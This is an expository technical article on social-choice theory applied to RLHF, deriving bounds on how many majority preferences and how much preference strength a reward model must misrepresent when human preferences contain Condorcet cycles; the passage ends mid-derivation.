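# How far a reward model can be from human preferences that contain Condorcet cycles: quantitative bounds

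## Pairwise preferences, reward models and majority cycles

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Labellers read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers fit a reward model to many such comparisons. The reward model is a function that gives each response to a prompt a single number, and developers then train the language model to write responses that score well.

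A reward model gives each response a single number, so if response A scores above B, and B above C, then A scores above C. But a majority of a group can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even when every member ranks the responses consistently. The Marquis de Condorcet described this in the eighteenth century, and such a loop of majority preferences is called a Condorcet cycle. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved that a reward can agree with every majority unless such a cycle exists. They left open how large the error is when one does.

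### From comparisons to a reward model

For one prompt and a finite set of responses to it, the preference probability P(i over j) is the share of people who prefer response i to response j, or the share of labels that record that preference, so P(i over j) and P(j over i) add up to one. A majority prefers i to j when P(i over j) is above one half.

Random labeller error only partly explains why most preference probabilities lie strictly between zero and one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. This includes the labeller's identity and the criterion the labeller applied. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, for example, labellers judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and training on the whole dataset mixes the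 two. The reward model receives the same data whether a preference probability of 0.6 arises because everyone is unsure or because 60 per cent of people firmly prefer i and 40 per cent firmly prefer j.

For much of the mathematics it is easier to work with log-odds:

log-odds of i over j = log [ P(i over j) / P(j over i) ]

The log-odds are zero for an even split and positive when a majority prefers i, and they change sign when i and j swap places. With natural logarithms, a two-thirds majority has log-odds of log 2, about 0.69, and a 90 per cent majority has log 9, about 2.20.

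A reward model needs some rule that connects its numbers to people's choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and assumes that

P(i over j) = exp(r(i)) / [ exp(r(i)) + exp(r(j)) ]

where r(i) is the reward of response i. Dividing this by the same expression for P(j over i) and taking logarithms gives a simpler statement of the assumption: the log-odds of i over j equal r(i) − r(j). Only differences matter, so adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes nothing.

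Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues describe the standard training procedure in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Developers first fine-tune a language model on good demonstrations, then sample pairs of responses from it, and people label the better one in each pair. The reward model often starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over the labelled pairs, where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function. This is maximum likelihood estimation, which fits the rewards to make the observed labels as probable as possible.

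Once the reward model is fixed, developers train the language model, now called the policy π, to maximise

average reward of π's responses − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model from which training starts, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π's distribution over responses has moved away from it. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it also preserves some variety in the output. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution, in which π(i) is proportional to π_ref(i) × exp(r(i)/β). For any two responses it follows that

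π(i)/π(j) = [ π_ref(i)/π_ref(j) ] × exp( (r(i) − r(j))/β )

so an error in a reward difference passes through an exponential before it reaches the policy. With β = 0.1, an error of 0.5 multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(5), roughly 148. As β goes to zero the policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward. Liu and colleagues study that limit, while noting that in practice developers stop training before the collapse is complete.

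Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The constraint still applies, because β log(π(i)/π_ref(i)) serves as the reward and must satisfy the same Bradley-Terry formula.

### Three rankings that no reward can reproduce

The standard example of a cycle uses three responses and three groups of people, each a third of the population. The first group ranks the responses A, B, C from best to worst, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B.

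| Comparison | Ranking A, B, C | Ranking B, C, A | Ranking C, A, B | Preference probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | agrees | disagrees | agrees | 2/3 |
| B over C | agrees | agrees | disagrees | 2/3 |
| C over A | disagrees | agrees | agrees | 2/3 |

A reward that agreed with all three majorities would need r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A), which together imply the contradiction r(A) > r(A). Each person's ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when the rankings are combined. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the majorities form a cycle for any group sizes, not only equal thirds, as long as each group makes up less than half of the population. For example, if the B, C, A group has share b, everyone else prefers A to B, and their share, 1 − b, is more than one half.

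Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use the same preference probabilities to show what goes wrong with the strengths of the preferences. Go around the loop and add up the reward differences:

[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0

The reward differences around the loop add up to zero because each reward is added once and subtracted once. The log-odds around the same loop add up to 3 log 2, about 2.08. A Bradley-Terry reward can match the log-odds only if this total, called the cycle sum, is zero. Dong and colleagues also distinguish this conflict from a more ordinary error, which occurs when a network's internal features do not distinguish two responses and it has to give both the same reward. A richer network removes that error, but it does not help in the three-ranking example, because no choice of rewards for the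 three responses can match the log-odds.

A reward model can still be fitted to such data, but *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* observes that the result depends on which pairs the dataset contains. Suppose labellers compare all three pairs equally often. By symmetry, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair. Now suppose they compare only A with B and B with C. A perfect fit then exists, with r(A) − r(B) = r(B) − r(C) = log 2. It ranks A highest and implies odds of four to one for A over C, a preference probability of 4/5, while the true probability is 1/3. A policy trained hard on this reward would always answer A, although two thirds of people prefer C to A.

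### When a reward can agree with every majority

Liu and colleagues require much less than a Bradley-Terry fit. In their definition, a reward captures the preferences if r(i) > r(j) whenever P(i over j) > 1/2. The gap between the two rewards can be any size, and a 51 per cent majority imposes the same requirement as a 99 per cent one. They chose the weakest condition they could so that a negative result would also cover all stricter ones.

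Their theorem applies to three or more responses with no ties, meaning that no preference probability equals exactly one half. In that case, a reward that captures the preferences exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle.

The argument from the three-ranking example proves one direction. Around a Condorcet cycle of any length, each reward would have to exceed the next, so the first would have to exceed itself.

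For the other direction, suppose there is no cycle. Then some response loses to no other by a majority. Otherwise, one could start at any response and keep moving to one that beats it, and with finitely many responses this walk would eventually revisit one, forming a cycle. Give the undefeated response the highest reward and remove it. The remaining responses also contain no cycle, so one of them is undefeated among those left and gets the next highest reward, and so on until every response has a reward. If a majority prefers i to j, the procedure cannot pick j while i remains, so i gets the higher reward.

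Liu and colleagues prove this direction slightly differently, using a path that runs through all the responses. The proof above has the small advantage of not using the no-ties assumption. When two responses tie, the definition allows either order.

The assumption does matter for a companion result. If there are no ties, any set of responses with a Condorcet cycle also contains a cyclic triangle, which is a Condorcet cycle of three responses. Let 1, 2, ..., k be the responses in a shortest cycle, ordered so that a majority prefers each to the next and prefers k to 1. If k is 3, the cycle is already a cyclic triangle. If k is larger, a majority cannot prefer k to 2, because 2, 3, ..., k would then form a shorter cycle. Since there are no ties, a majority must prefer 2 to k, so 1, 2 and k form a cyclic triangle.

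The reduction can fail when there are ties. For example, if four groups of equal size have the rankings ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, then three quarters of the people prefer A to B, and likewise B to C, C to D and D to A, which is a cycle of four. But A ties with C, and B ties with D, so no triangle is cyclic. Liu and colleagues use these four rankings in a proof that a panel of four labellers can produce a cycle. Large populations rarely split exactly in half, and an odd number of people who each rank all the responses cannot do so. In small panels of even size, however, a search for triangles may miss a longer cycle.

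With this reduction, checking every set of three responses is enough to determine whether any reward captures the preferences. Liu and colleagues also use it to show that, under certain models of random rankings, cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows.

### The stricter Bradley-Terry condition

A reward can match the direction of every preference and still misstate how strong the preferences are. The Bradley-Terry model requires every log-odds to equal a reward difference, which is a much stricter condition than matching directions. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) states that an exact Bradley-Terry reward exists if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of compared responses. The result assumes that all preference probabilities are strictly between zero and one and that chains of comparisons connect all the responses.

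If the log-odds are reward differences, they cancel around every cycle, as they did for A, B and C. Conversely, if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle, we can set the reward of one response to zero and find the reward of any other by adding up the log-odds along a path of comparisons from it to the starting response. Any two paths give the same total, because going out along one and back along the other makes a cycle, whose sum is zero. The rewards are therefore well defined, and their differences match the log-odds.

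Every log-odds around a Condorcet cycle is positive, so the cycle sum is positive too, which rules out a Bradley-Terry reward. But preferences without Condorcet cycles can still have cycle sums far from zero. Xing gives an example with three responses in which the log-odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C. The majority preferences all agree with the order A, B, C, but the cycle sum is ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε. With ε = 0.4, the preference probabilities are about 0.60, 0.60 and 0.88. A Bradley-Terry reward that matched A over B and B over C would imply a probability of about 0.92 for A over C, instead of 0.60.

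In this example the fitted reward also gets the order wrong. If labellers compare the three pairs equally often and ε is small, the fitted rewards are close to 8ε/3 for A, 10ε/3 for B and zero for C, which places B above A. Xing reports that the exact solution at ε = 0.4 also places B above A. B ranks first because of its lopsided win over C. Xing suggests that such data might arise because the difference between B and C is easy for labellers to notice, while the difference between A and the others is not.

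Preferences fall into three classes. In the first, a Bradley-Terry reward fits the preferences exactly. In the second, some reward captures them, but no Bradley-Terry reward fits them exactly. In the third, no reward captures them, and only this class has Condorcet cycles. The second class matters for bounding the error by cycles, because the fitted model's error can be large there even though there are no Condorcet cycles.

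### Condorcet winners and Borda scores

Two common ways to pick a best response from pairwise preferences are to choose the Condorcet winner or the highest Borda score. A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. There can be at most one. If majority preferences have no ties or cycles, they rank the responses, and the top one is the Condorcet winner. A response's Borda score is its average win rate against the others, and the response with the highest score need not be the Condorcet winner.

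Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even when the Bradley-Terry assumption fails, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses by Borda score, given unlimited data and an equal chance of each pair being compared. In Xing's example at ε = 0.4, B has a Borda score of about 0.64 and A has 0.60, which explains the reversal.

Liu and colleagues give an example with five labellers. Two rank the responses A, B, C and three rank them C, A, B. There is no cycle, and C is the Condorcet winner because three of the five prefer it to each of the others. But A has a higher Borda score. All five labellers prefer A to B and two prefer A to C, so A's average vote share is 0.7, while C's is 0.6. A policy that fully maximizes the fitted reward always answers A, even though some reward function agrees with every majority.

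A cycle can also leave the final choice unaffected. In another of their examples, three responses form a cycle with majorities of 51, 51 and 54 per cent, and a fourth response beats each of them with between 51 and 53 per cent. The fourth response is the Condorcet winner and also has the highest Borda score, 0.52, so a reward model fitted to equally frequent comparisons ranks it first despite the cycle among the other three.

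### The open question and the five gaps

In their closing discussion, Liu and colleagues call for numerical bounds on the "approximation gap" and suggest that its size may depend on the number and arrangement of cycles. They write that such bounds would give a better idea of how much distortion reward-based RLHF introduces. They also raise a related question about narrower classes of reward, such as those in which P(i over j) depends only on r(i) − r(j). The Bradley-Terry model belongs to that class.

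They do not define the approximation gap. Their theorem gives a yes-or-no answer, and there is more than one way to turn it into a quantity. At least five are measurable:

1. The majorities contradicted are the pairs of responses that the reward puts in the opposite order to the majority.
2. The preference strengths lost are what remains of the log-odds after subtracting the closest possible set of reward differences.
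3. The loss from mispredicted choices is how much worse the reward model predicts people's labels than the true preference probabilities would.
4. The head-to-head defeats of the chosen response come down to how far above one half the best rival's win rate against the trained policy can go.
5. The average utility lost is the shortfall between the benefit people get from the trained policy and the most that any policy could give them.

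A bound on one of these measures need not bound another. In a cycle of three responses where every majority is 51 per cent, any reward that gives the responses different numbers contradicts at least one majority, just as it would if the majorities were 99 per cent. Yet the log-odds are only 0.04 each, and a reward model that predicts an even split everywhere is off by only one percentage point per pair. In Xing's example, by contrast, the order A, B, C contradicts no majority, but as B's majority over C approaches 100 per cent while A's majorities stay at 60 per cent, the cycle sum grows without limit, and so does the part of the preference strengths that no reward can express.

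Even when preferences contain no cycle and a Bradley-Terry reward model fits them perfectly, the model can favour the response with lower average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. For the low-income minority, that information may determine whether they can afford to go. Suppose, with utilities made up for illustration, that 80 per cent of users gain 0.1 each when the chatbot leaves the grant out, and 20 per cent gain 1 each when it includes it. There can be no cycle with only two responses. A reward difference of log 4 in favour of leaving the grant out reproduces the preference probability of 0.8 exactly, so the model favours the majority's choice. That response has an average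 utility of 0.08, against 0.2 for the one that includes the grant.

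## How many majority preferences a reward must contradict

The majority preferences among responses to a prompt form a graph in which each response is a point and an arrow runs from i to j whenever a majority prefers i to j. If there are no ties, every pair of responses has exactly one arrow, so n responses have n(n − 1)/2 arrows. This graph is called a tournament because it could also record who beat whom in a round-robin competition.

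A reward that gives each response a different score ranks them from best to worst. It contradicts an arrow when it puts the preferred response lower, so only the ranking matters for this gap. Equal rewards need a convention, since a reward that scored every response the same would reverse no majority preference but also agree with none. Liu and colleagues count an equal score as a failure. Under that rule, breaking a tie never adds a failure, so it is enough to consider rankings without ties.

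Let F be the smallest number of arrows that any ranking contradicts. F is usually called the feedback arc set number, and it equals the size of the smallest feedback arc set, which is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycle. The arrows that a ranking contradicts form such a set, because all the others point down the ranking. Conversely, if removing a set of arrows leaves no cycle, repeatedly taking a response that is undefeated among those left, ignoring the removed arrows, gives a ranking that contradicts only arrows in that set.

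F is zero when there is no Condorcet cycle and one in the three-ranking example. Every reward model contradicts at least F majority preferences, regardless of network size or the amount of training data, and a fitted reward model may contradict more.

### Counting cyclic triangles from wins

*On the method of paired comparisons* (Kendall and Babington Smith, 1940) introduced the oldest measure of how cyclic a set of comparisons is, the number of cyclic triangles, usually written d. The number of wins of each response determines d, so there is no need to check the triangles one by one.

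Let w(i) be the number of responses that i beats. In any three responses that do not form a cyclic triangle, exactly one beats the other two. In a cyclic triangle none does. Response i beats both of the others in w(i)(w(i) − 1)/2 sets of three, so adding this up over all responses counts every non-cyclic set once. Subtracting from the total number of sets of three gives

d = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ w(i)(w(i) − 1)/2

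In Liu and colleagues' example, a Condorcet winner beats three responses that form a cycle, so the win counts are 3, 1, 1 and 1. The winner beats both other responses in three of the four sets of three, which leaves one cyclic triangle.

The wins always add up to n(n − 1)/2, and the sum being subtracted is smallest when they are spread as evenly as possible. For odd n every response can have (n − 1)/2 wins. For even n, half of the responses have n/2 wins and half have one fewer. Substituting these gives the maximum values of d that Kułakowski (2017), in *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties*, quotes from Kendall and Babington Smith:

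- (n³ − n)/24 when n is odd
- (n³ − 4n)/24 when n is even

Nine responses form 84 sets of three, of which at most 30 can be cyclic triangles. As the number of responses, n, grows, the largest possible share falls towards one quarter. Kendall and Babington Smith's consistency coefficient is one minus the ratio of d, the number of cyclic triangles, to its maximum. It equals one when there are no cycles and zero when d is at its maximum.

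Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, preferred to count individual inconsistencies. He objected that Kendall and Babington Smith had justified using triangles as the unit only by simplicity and convenience. His objection matters for reward models because a reward contradicts preferences on individual pairs, and F counts those pairs. The question is then how far d determines F.

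### Bounds from the number of triangles

For n responses without ties,

d/(n − 2) ≤ F ≤ d

Any ranking must contradict at least one arrow of every cyclic triangle. Each arrow belongs to only n − 2 triangles, one for each possible third response, so if a ranking contradicts F arrows, there can be at most F(n − 2) cyclic triangles. F is therefore at least the number of cyclic triangles divided by n − 2.

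The upper bound comes from a sorting procedure by Ailon, Charikar and Newman, explained in Northwestern University's lecture notes *Ordering Tournaments*. The procedure picks any response p as the pivot, places the responses that beat p above it and the responses that p beats below it, then sorts each group the same way.

The resulting ranking respects every arrow between a pivot and the other responses in its group. It contradicts an arrow from i to j only if, at some stage, j was placed above a pivot p and i below it. Then j beats p, p beats i, and i beats j, so the three form a cyclic triangle, and we assign the contradicted arrow to that triangle. No triangle is assigned two arrows, because the three responses are never in the same group again once p has separated i from j. The ranking therefore contradicts at most d arrows, whichever pivots are chosen.

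Both bounds can be exact. Reversing one arrow in a perfect ranking of n responses, so that the bottom response beats the top one, creates n − 2 cyclic triangles, one for each response in between. F is one, which matches the lower bound. Stacking k separate cycles of three responses, so that every response in a higher cycle beats every response in a lower one, gives k cyclic triangles with no arrow in common. A ranking must contradict one arrow in each triangle and need not contradict any others, so F is k, which matches the upper bound.

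These two constructions can have the same n and d. With 30 responses, ten stacked cycles of three give d = 10 and F = 10. A ranking that is perfect except that the twelfth response beats the first also gives d = 10, with one triangle for each response between them, but F = 1. The number of cycles therefore does not determine how many majorities a reward must contradict, even for a fixed number of responses. F differs because the ten triangles all share one arrow in the second construction and share none in the first.

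A method can also find a poor ranking even when F is small. The Northwestern notes apply PageRank, which ranks items by how often a random walk visits them, to the example where the bottom response beats the top one. The walk visits the top response often and tends to move from there to the bottom response, so PageRank places the bottom response high. The resulting ranking contradicts a number of arrows proportional to n, while the best ranking contradicts only one.

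The upper bound can fail when some pairs tie. In the earlier example of a four-response cycle with two tied pairs, d is zero, yet every ranking contradicts at least one majority. Kułakowski extends the triangle count to comparisons with ties, but his count includes inconsistencies that don't force a reward to contradict a majority. He classes three responses as inconsistent when, for example, two pairs tie and the third does not. Under this definition, four responses can have four inconsistent triangles, compared with at most two when there are no ties. A reward can capture his four-response example in Liu and colleagues' sense, because a tie places no requirement on the rewards.

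### Accounting for overlap

If a tournament contains several cyclic triangles with no arrow in common, F is at least their number. A fractional version of this idea gives a better bound. Assign each cyclic triangle a weight of zero or more so that, for every arrow, the weights of the triangles containing it add up to at most one. Let ν* be the largest total weight that such an assignment can reach. Then

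ν* ≤ F ≤ 3ν*

To prove the first inequality, we use the best ranking, which contradicts F arrows, the fewest possible. Every triangle contains at least one of these F arrows, so adding up the weights of the triangles through each of them counts every triangle's weight at least once. The weights of the triangles through any one arrow sum to at most one, so the total weight is at most F.

The second inequality uses the same sorting procedure, with each pivot chosen at random. Let p(t) be the probability that triangle t receives a charge, which happens when one of its responses becomes the pivot while all three are still in the same group. The expected number of contradicted arrows is the sum of p(t) over all cyclic triangles. Given that t receives a charge, each of its three responses is equally likely to have been the pivot, so each of its three arrows has a one-in-three chance of being the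 one contradicted. The procedure charges an arrow to at most one triangle in any run. For every arrow, the values of p(t)/3 over the triangles containing it therefore add up to at most one, so these values are a valid assignment of weights. Their total over all cyclic triangles is a third of the expected number of contradictions and cannot exceed ν*. Some run contradicts no more arrows than the average, so F is at most 3ν*.

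Choosing pivots at random gives a ranking that contradicts, in expectation, at most 3F majority preferences. Computing ν* means solving a linear programme, which standard software does quickly.

Two tournaments of seven responses show how much more information ν* can give than d. With the responses arranged in a circle, each response in the first tournament beats the next three clockwise. In the second, each beats the responses one, two and four places ahead. Every response has three wins in both tournaments, so both have 14 cyclic triangles, the maximum for n = 7.

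In the second tournament, seven of the triangles consist of a step of one place, then two, then four. Together they use each of the 21 arrows exactly once, so F ≥ 7. If we cut the circle at any point and rank the responses clockwise from there, the ranking contradicts exactly the arrows that cross the cut. There are 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 of these, so F = 7.

The same cut in the first tournament contradicts 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 arrows, so F is at most 6. Seven triangles have steps of one, three and three places, and seven have steps of two, two and three. Weights of 1/4 on each triangle of the first kind and 1/2 on each of the second satisfy the condition at every arrow and add up to 5.25, so F is at least 5.25. F is a whole number, so it must be 6.

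| Seven responses | Cyclic triangles d | Range for F from d | ν* | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ranking, except that the bottom beats the top | 5 | 1 to 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Two stacked cycles of three, and one response below them | 2 | 1 to 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Each beats the next three | 14 | 3 to 14 | 5.25 | 6 |
| Each beats those 1, 2 and 4 places ahead | 14 | 3 to 14 | 7 | 7 |

The first two rows also show that F can rise when the number of triangles falls.

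Triangles are enough to detect whether any cycle exists, but longer cycles can improve the lower bound on F. For example, if five responses are arranged in a circle and each beats the next two, there are five cyclic triangles, each made of one arrow that spans one place and two arrows that span two. Only five arrows span two places, so at most two triangles can be chosen with no arrow in common. The fractional bound for triangles is 2.5. Two triangles and one cycle of four can together use all ten arrows exactly once, which shows directly that F is at least 3. Cutting the circle gives a ranking with 3 contradictions, so F is exactly 3.

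The largest number of cycles with no shared arrow does not always equal F. Song, Yang and Zang (2026), in *Tournament Ranking*, study the tournaments in which the two numbers agree for every choice of whole-number weights on the arrows. Chen and colleagues had earlier proved that these are the tournaments that contain none of four small patterns. Every tournament on five responses is in this class. For the class, Song and colleagues give algorithms that find the best ranking in time of order n⁹ and a largest collection of cycles in time of order n⁷. They also report that, for tournaments in general, deciding whether a tournament has as many arrow-disjoint cycles as its feedback arc set number is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

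### The worst case

F is at most half of the arrows, because each arrow agrees with either a given ranking or its reverse, so one of the two contradicts at most half of them. Spencer improved this bound slightly, and Alon extended the result to weighted arrows in *Voting paradoxes and digraphs realizations*. For any weights, some ranking agrees with at least 1/2 + c/√n of the total weight, and his proof works with c = 1/16. With n = 100 responses and 4,950 arrows, F is therefore at most 2,444.

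That is hardly better than half, and little improvement is possible. De la Vega proved that if a fair coin decides the direction of each arrow, then with probability approaching one as n grows, every ranking agrees with at most half of the arrows plus a constant times n^(3/2). There are about n²/2 arrows, so the excess becomes a negligible fraction of them and F approaches half of all pairs.

A short calculation gives the same result as de la Vega's theorem, apart from an extra factor of √(log n). Let N be the number of arrows. By a standard bound on coin flips, the probability that a given ranking agrees with more than N/2 + t of them is at most exp(−2t²/N). If t = n^(3/2) × √(log n), this probability is less than exp(−4n log n). There are n! rankings, which is less than exp(n log n), so the probability that at least one ranking agrees with more than N/2 + t arrows is less than exp(−3n log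 n).

Explicit tournaments can be almost as bad. Let n be a prime that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, and let i beat j when i − j leaves the same remainder as a perfect square when divided by n. Alon cites a proof that every ranking of such a tournament agrees with at most a 1/2 + O(log n/√n) share of the arrows. The seven-response tournament with steps of one, two and four is the n = 7 case with all arrows reversed, and this reversal does not change F.

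Every response in these tournaments has (n − 1)/2 wins, as does every response in the circular tournament, where each response beats the next (n − 1)/2 around the circle. Cutting that circle into a ranking contradicts only (n² − 1)/8 majorities, about a quarter of the total. So two sets of majorities can have identical win counts and the maximum possible number of cyclic triangles, yet one can force a reward to contradict about twice as many majorities as the other.

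The triangle-based bound ν* also falls short of F in the worst case. Each triangle uses three arrows, so ν* is at most a third of the number of arrows. When F is close to half the number of arrows, F is therefore at least about 1.5 times ν*.

### Patterns that consistent people can produce

McGarvey (1953) proved in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* that any pattern of majority preferences can arise from people who each rank the responses consistently. The worst tournaments can therefore arise from such people, even if coin flips are a poor model of human preferences.

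The construction adds two people for every arrow. For an arrow from i to j, the first person ranks i first, j second and the remaining responses in some fixed order. The second ranks the remaining responses in the opposite order, followed by i and then j. Both prefer i to j, but they disagree about every other pair. The resulting n(n − 1) people therefore produce the required majorities, and *What Majority Decisions Are Possible* gives the same number for McGarvey's proof. Later results that Alon cites reduce this to the order of n/log n people, and some tournaments need that many.

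McGarvey's majorities each win by only two people, so with ten responses and 90 people, every comparison splits 46 to 44. Alon asked how large the smallest margin can be, where the margin is the share of people who agree with the majority minus the share who disagree. He proved that for any tournament on n responses, some population of people with consistent rankings makes every margin at least c/√n, where c is a positive constant. For almost all tournaments, the smallest margin cannot be of larger order than 1/√n.

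He proves that such a population exists by treating the problem as a game. One player picks an arrow, the other picks a ranking, and the second player scores a point if the ranking agrees with the arrow. By the result on weighted arrows, for any random mixture of arrows the first player uses, some ranking scores at least 1/2 + c/√n on average. The minimax theorem then implies that some random mixture of rankings scores at least this much on average against every arrow, and that mixture is the required population.

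The argument for the other direction gives a bound on F that uses the size of the majorities. Suppose every majority includes at least a share s of the people, and each person has a consistent ranking. Pick a person at random and use that person's ranking as the reward's ranking. It contradicts each arrow with probability at most 1 − s, so on average it contradicts at most that share of the arrows, and

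F ≤ (1 − s) × n(n − 1)/2

If every majority is at least 60 per cent, some reward contradicts at most 40 per cent of the majorities. The bound is exact in the three-ranking example, where s is 2/3 and F is 1/3.

If every majority is larger than two thirds, there are no cycles and F is zero. This is because a consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three arrows in a cyclic triangle, so the three preference probabilities around the triangle add up to at most 2, and the smallest is at most 2/3. A reward can be forced to contradict nearly half of the majorities only when there are many responses and at least some of the majorities are close to an even split.

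### Giving larger majorities more weight

The Kemeny rule is the usual way to account for the size of the majorities. It picks the ranking that disagrees with a randomly chosen person on the fewest pairs, on average. If a majority with share s prefers i to j, ranking i above j adds 1 − s to this average, and ranking j above i adds s. The difference, 2s − 1, is the margin. The average for a ranking, called its Kemeny score, is therefore an amount that is the same for every ranking plus the sum of the margins of the majorities it contradicts.

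The ranking that contradicts the fewest majorities can have more disagreements with individual people than another ranking does. Suppose 45 per cent of people rank four responses D, A, B, C, another 45 per cent rank them B, C, D, A, and the remaining 10 per cent rank them A, B, C, D. Then everyone prefers B to C, 90 per cent prefer D to A, and 55 per cent hold each of the other four majority preferences: A over B, A over C, B over D and C over D. The ranking A, B, C, D contradicts only the majority for D over A, which has a margin of 0.8, but people disagree with it on an average of 2.7 pairs. The ranking D, A, B, C contradicts two majorities, each with a margin of 0.1, and people disagree with it on an average of 2.1 pairs. This is the lowest possible average, so D, A, B, C is a Kemeny ranking.

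The packing bound still holds if the limit at each arrow is its margin instead of one. This example has two cyclic triangles, which share the arrow from D to A. Each can have a weight of 0.1, and their total of 0.2 equals the smallest sum of margins that a ranking can contradict.

The worst case is also much milder when contradictions are weighted by margin, provided that people rank consistently. A randomly chosen person's ranking contradicts an arrow of margin m with probability (1 − m)/2, so the expected contradicted margin at that arrow is m(1 − m)/2, which is at most 1/8. Some ranking therefore has an average contradicted margin of at most 1/8 per pair, however many cycles there are. The three-ranking example comes close to this bound, since any ranking contradicts at least one of its three arrows, each of margin 1/3, for an average of at least 1/9.

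### Finding the best ranking

Alon, building on work by Ailon, Charikar and Newman, proved that computing F is NP-hard even for tournaments. F is still practical to compute for a single prompt with up to about twenty responses. Let C(S) be the fewest arrows that a ranking of the set S must contradict. Putting response i last contradicts the arrows from i to the rest of S, so C(S) is the minimum, over the members i of S, of C(S without i) plus the number of members that i beats. A computer can work up from the smallest sets, calculating about a million values for 20 responses. The number of values doubles with each additional response.

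For larger sets, *How to rank with few errors* (Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy, 2006) gives a polynomial-time approximation scheme. For any fixed ε above zero, it finds a ranking that contradicts, in expectation, fewer than (1 + ε) times the minimum number of majority preferences. Its running time is polynomial in n but doubly exponential in 1/ε. The method starts from a ranking within a constant factor of the best, obtained either with random pivots or by sorting responses by number of wins, and then moves single responses to better positions until no such move helps.

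If even the best ranking contradicts a substantial share of all pairs, an older method with an error of at most a small multiple of n² is accurate enough. If it contradicts only a small share, the improved ranking and the best one put most responses in similar positions, so the algorithm can cut the ranking in two at a random point and treat the halves separately with little loss.

The scheme also works for the Kemeny rule, but its guarantee applies to the whole Kemeny score, including the disagreements that no ranking can avoid. In the example with four responses, the minimum score is 2.1, of which 1.9 is unavoidable. A score within 10 per cent of the minimum could be as high as 2.31, which allows contradicted margins of 0.41, about twice the best possible 0.2. Ailon, Charikar and Newman (2005) proved in *Proofs of Conjectures in Aggregating Inconsistent Information* that, when the weights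 are preference probabilities, a pivot method guided by a linear programme comes within a factor of 5/2 of the minimum. The factor improves to 2 when the probabilities around every triangle add up to between 1 and 2, as they must when each person's preferences are consistent. If the individual rankings are available, taking the better of the pivot ranking and a randomly chosen person's ranking lowers the factor to 4/3.

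All of these guarantees require a comparison for every pair of responses. If labellers compared only some pairs, the arrows no longer form a tournament and the approximation becomes much harder. Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy note that for general sets of arrows it is NP-hard to come within a factor of about 1.36 of the minimum. According to Song and colleagues, the best known algorithm guarantees only a factor of order log n × log log n.

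## How much of the preference strengths a reward cannot express

Finding the rewards whose differences come closest to the log-odds is much easier than finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest majorities, which is NP-hard. If closeness is measured by least squares, finding the rewards only requires solving a set of linear equations. Subtracting their differences from the log-odds leaves the cyclic part, whose size measures how much of the preference strengths no reward can express.

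In *The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count*, Zwicker (1991) took this split from electrical engineering, where it describes currents in a circuit, and applied it to vote margins. In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) used it to develop a ranking method now known as HodgeRank. The method also works when some comparisons are missing or some pairs are compared more often than others, and it accepts either log-odds or differences in probability as input.

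### The closest reward differences

Let ℓ(i,j) be the log-odds of i over j, and let w(i,j) be the weight of the pair, for example its share of all comparisons. A pair that nobody compared has weight zero. The method chooses the rewards that minimise

Σ w(i,j) × [ ℓ(i,j) − (r(i) − r(j)) ]²

where the sum counts each pair once. The cyclic part is the remainder, c(i,j) = ℓ(i,j) − (r(i) − r(j)).

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each reward is zero. This gives one condition for every response i:

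Σ w(i,j) × c(i,j) = 0, summing over j

The cyclic part therefore balances at each response. If i does better against some rivals than the rewards imply, it does worse against others by the same weighted amount. Substituting the definition of c gives the equations for the rewards:

r(i) × Σ w(i,j) − Σ w(i,j) r(j) = Σ w(i,j) ℓ(i,j)

These equations determine the rewards up to an additive constant, as long as chains of comparisons connect all the responses. According to Jiang and colleagues, solving them takes on the order of n³ operations. When every pair has the same weight, no solver is needed. If the constant is chosen so that the rewards add up to zero, r(i) is the sum of i's log-odds against all the other responses, divided by n.

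The balance condition also makes the two parts orthogonal. Take any scores s(i), multiply the difference s(i) − s(j) by w(i,j) c(i,j), and add up over all pairs. Collecting the terms that contain s(i) gives s(i) times the balance sum at i, which is zero, so the whole total is zero. With the fitted rewards as the scores, the cross term in the square of ℓ = (r(i) − r(j)) + c disappears, which leaves

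Σ w(i,j) ℓ(i,j)² = Σ w(i,j) (r(i) − r(j))² + Σ w(i,j) c(i,j)²

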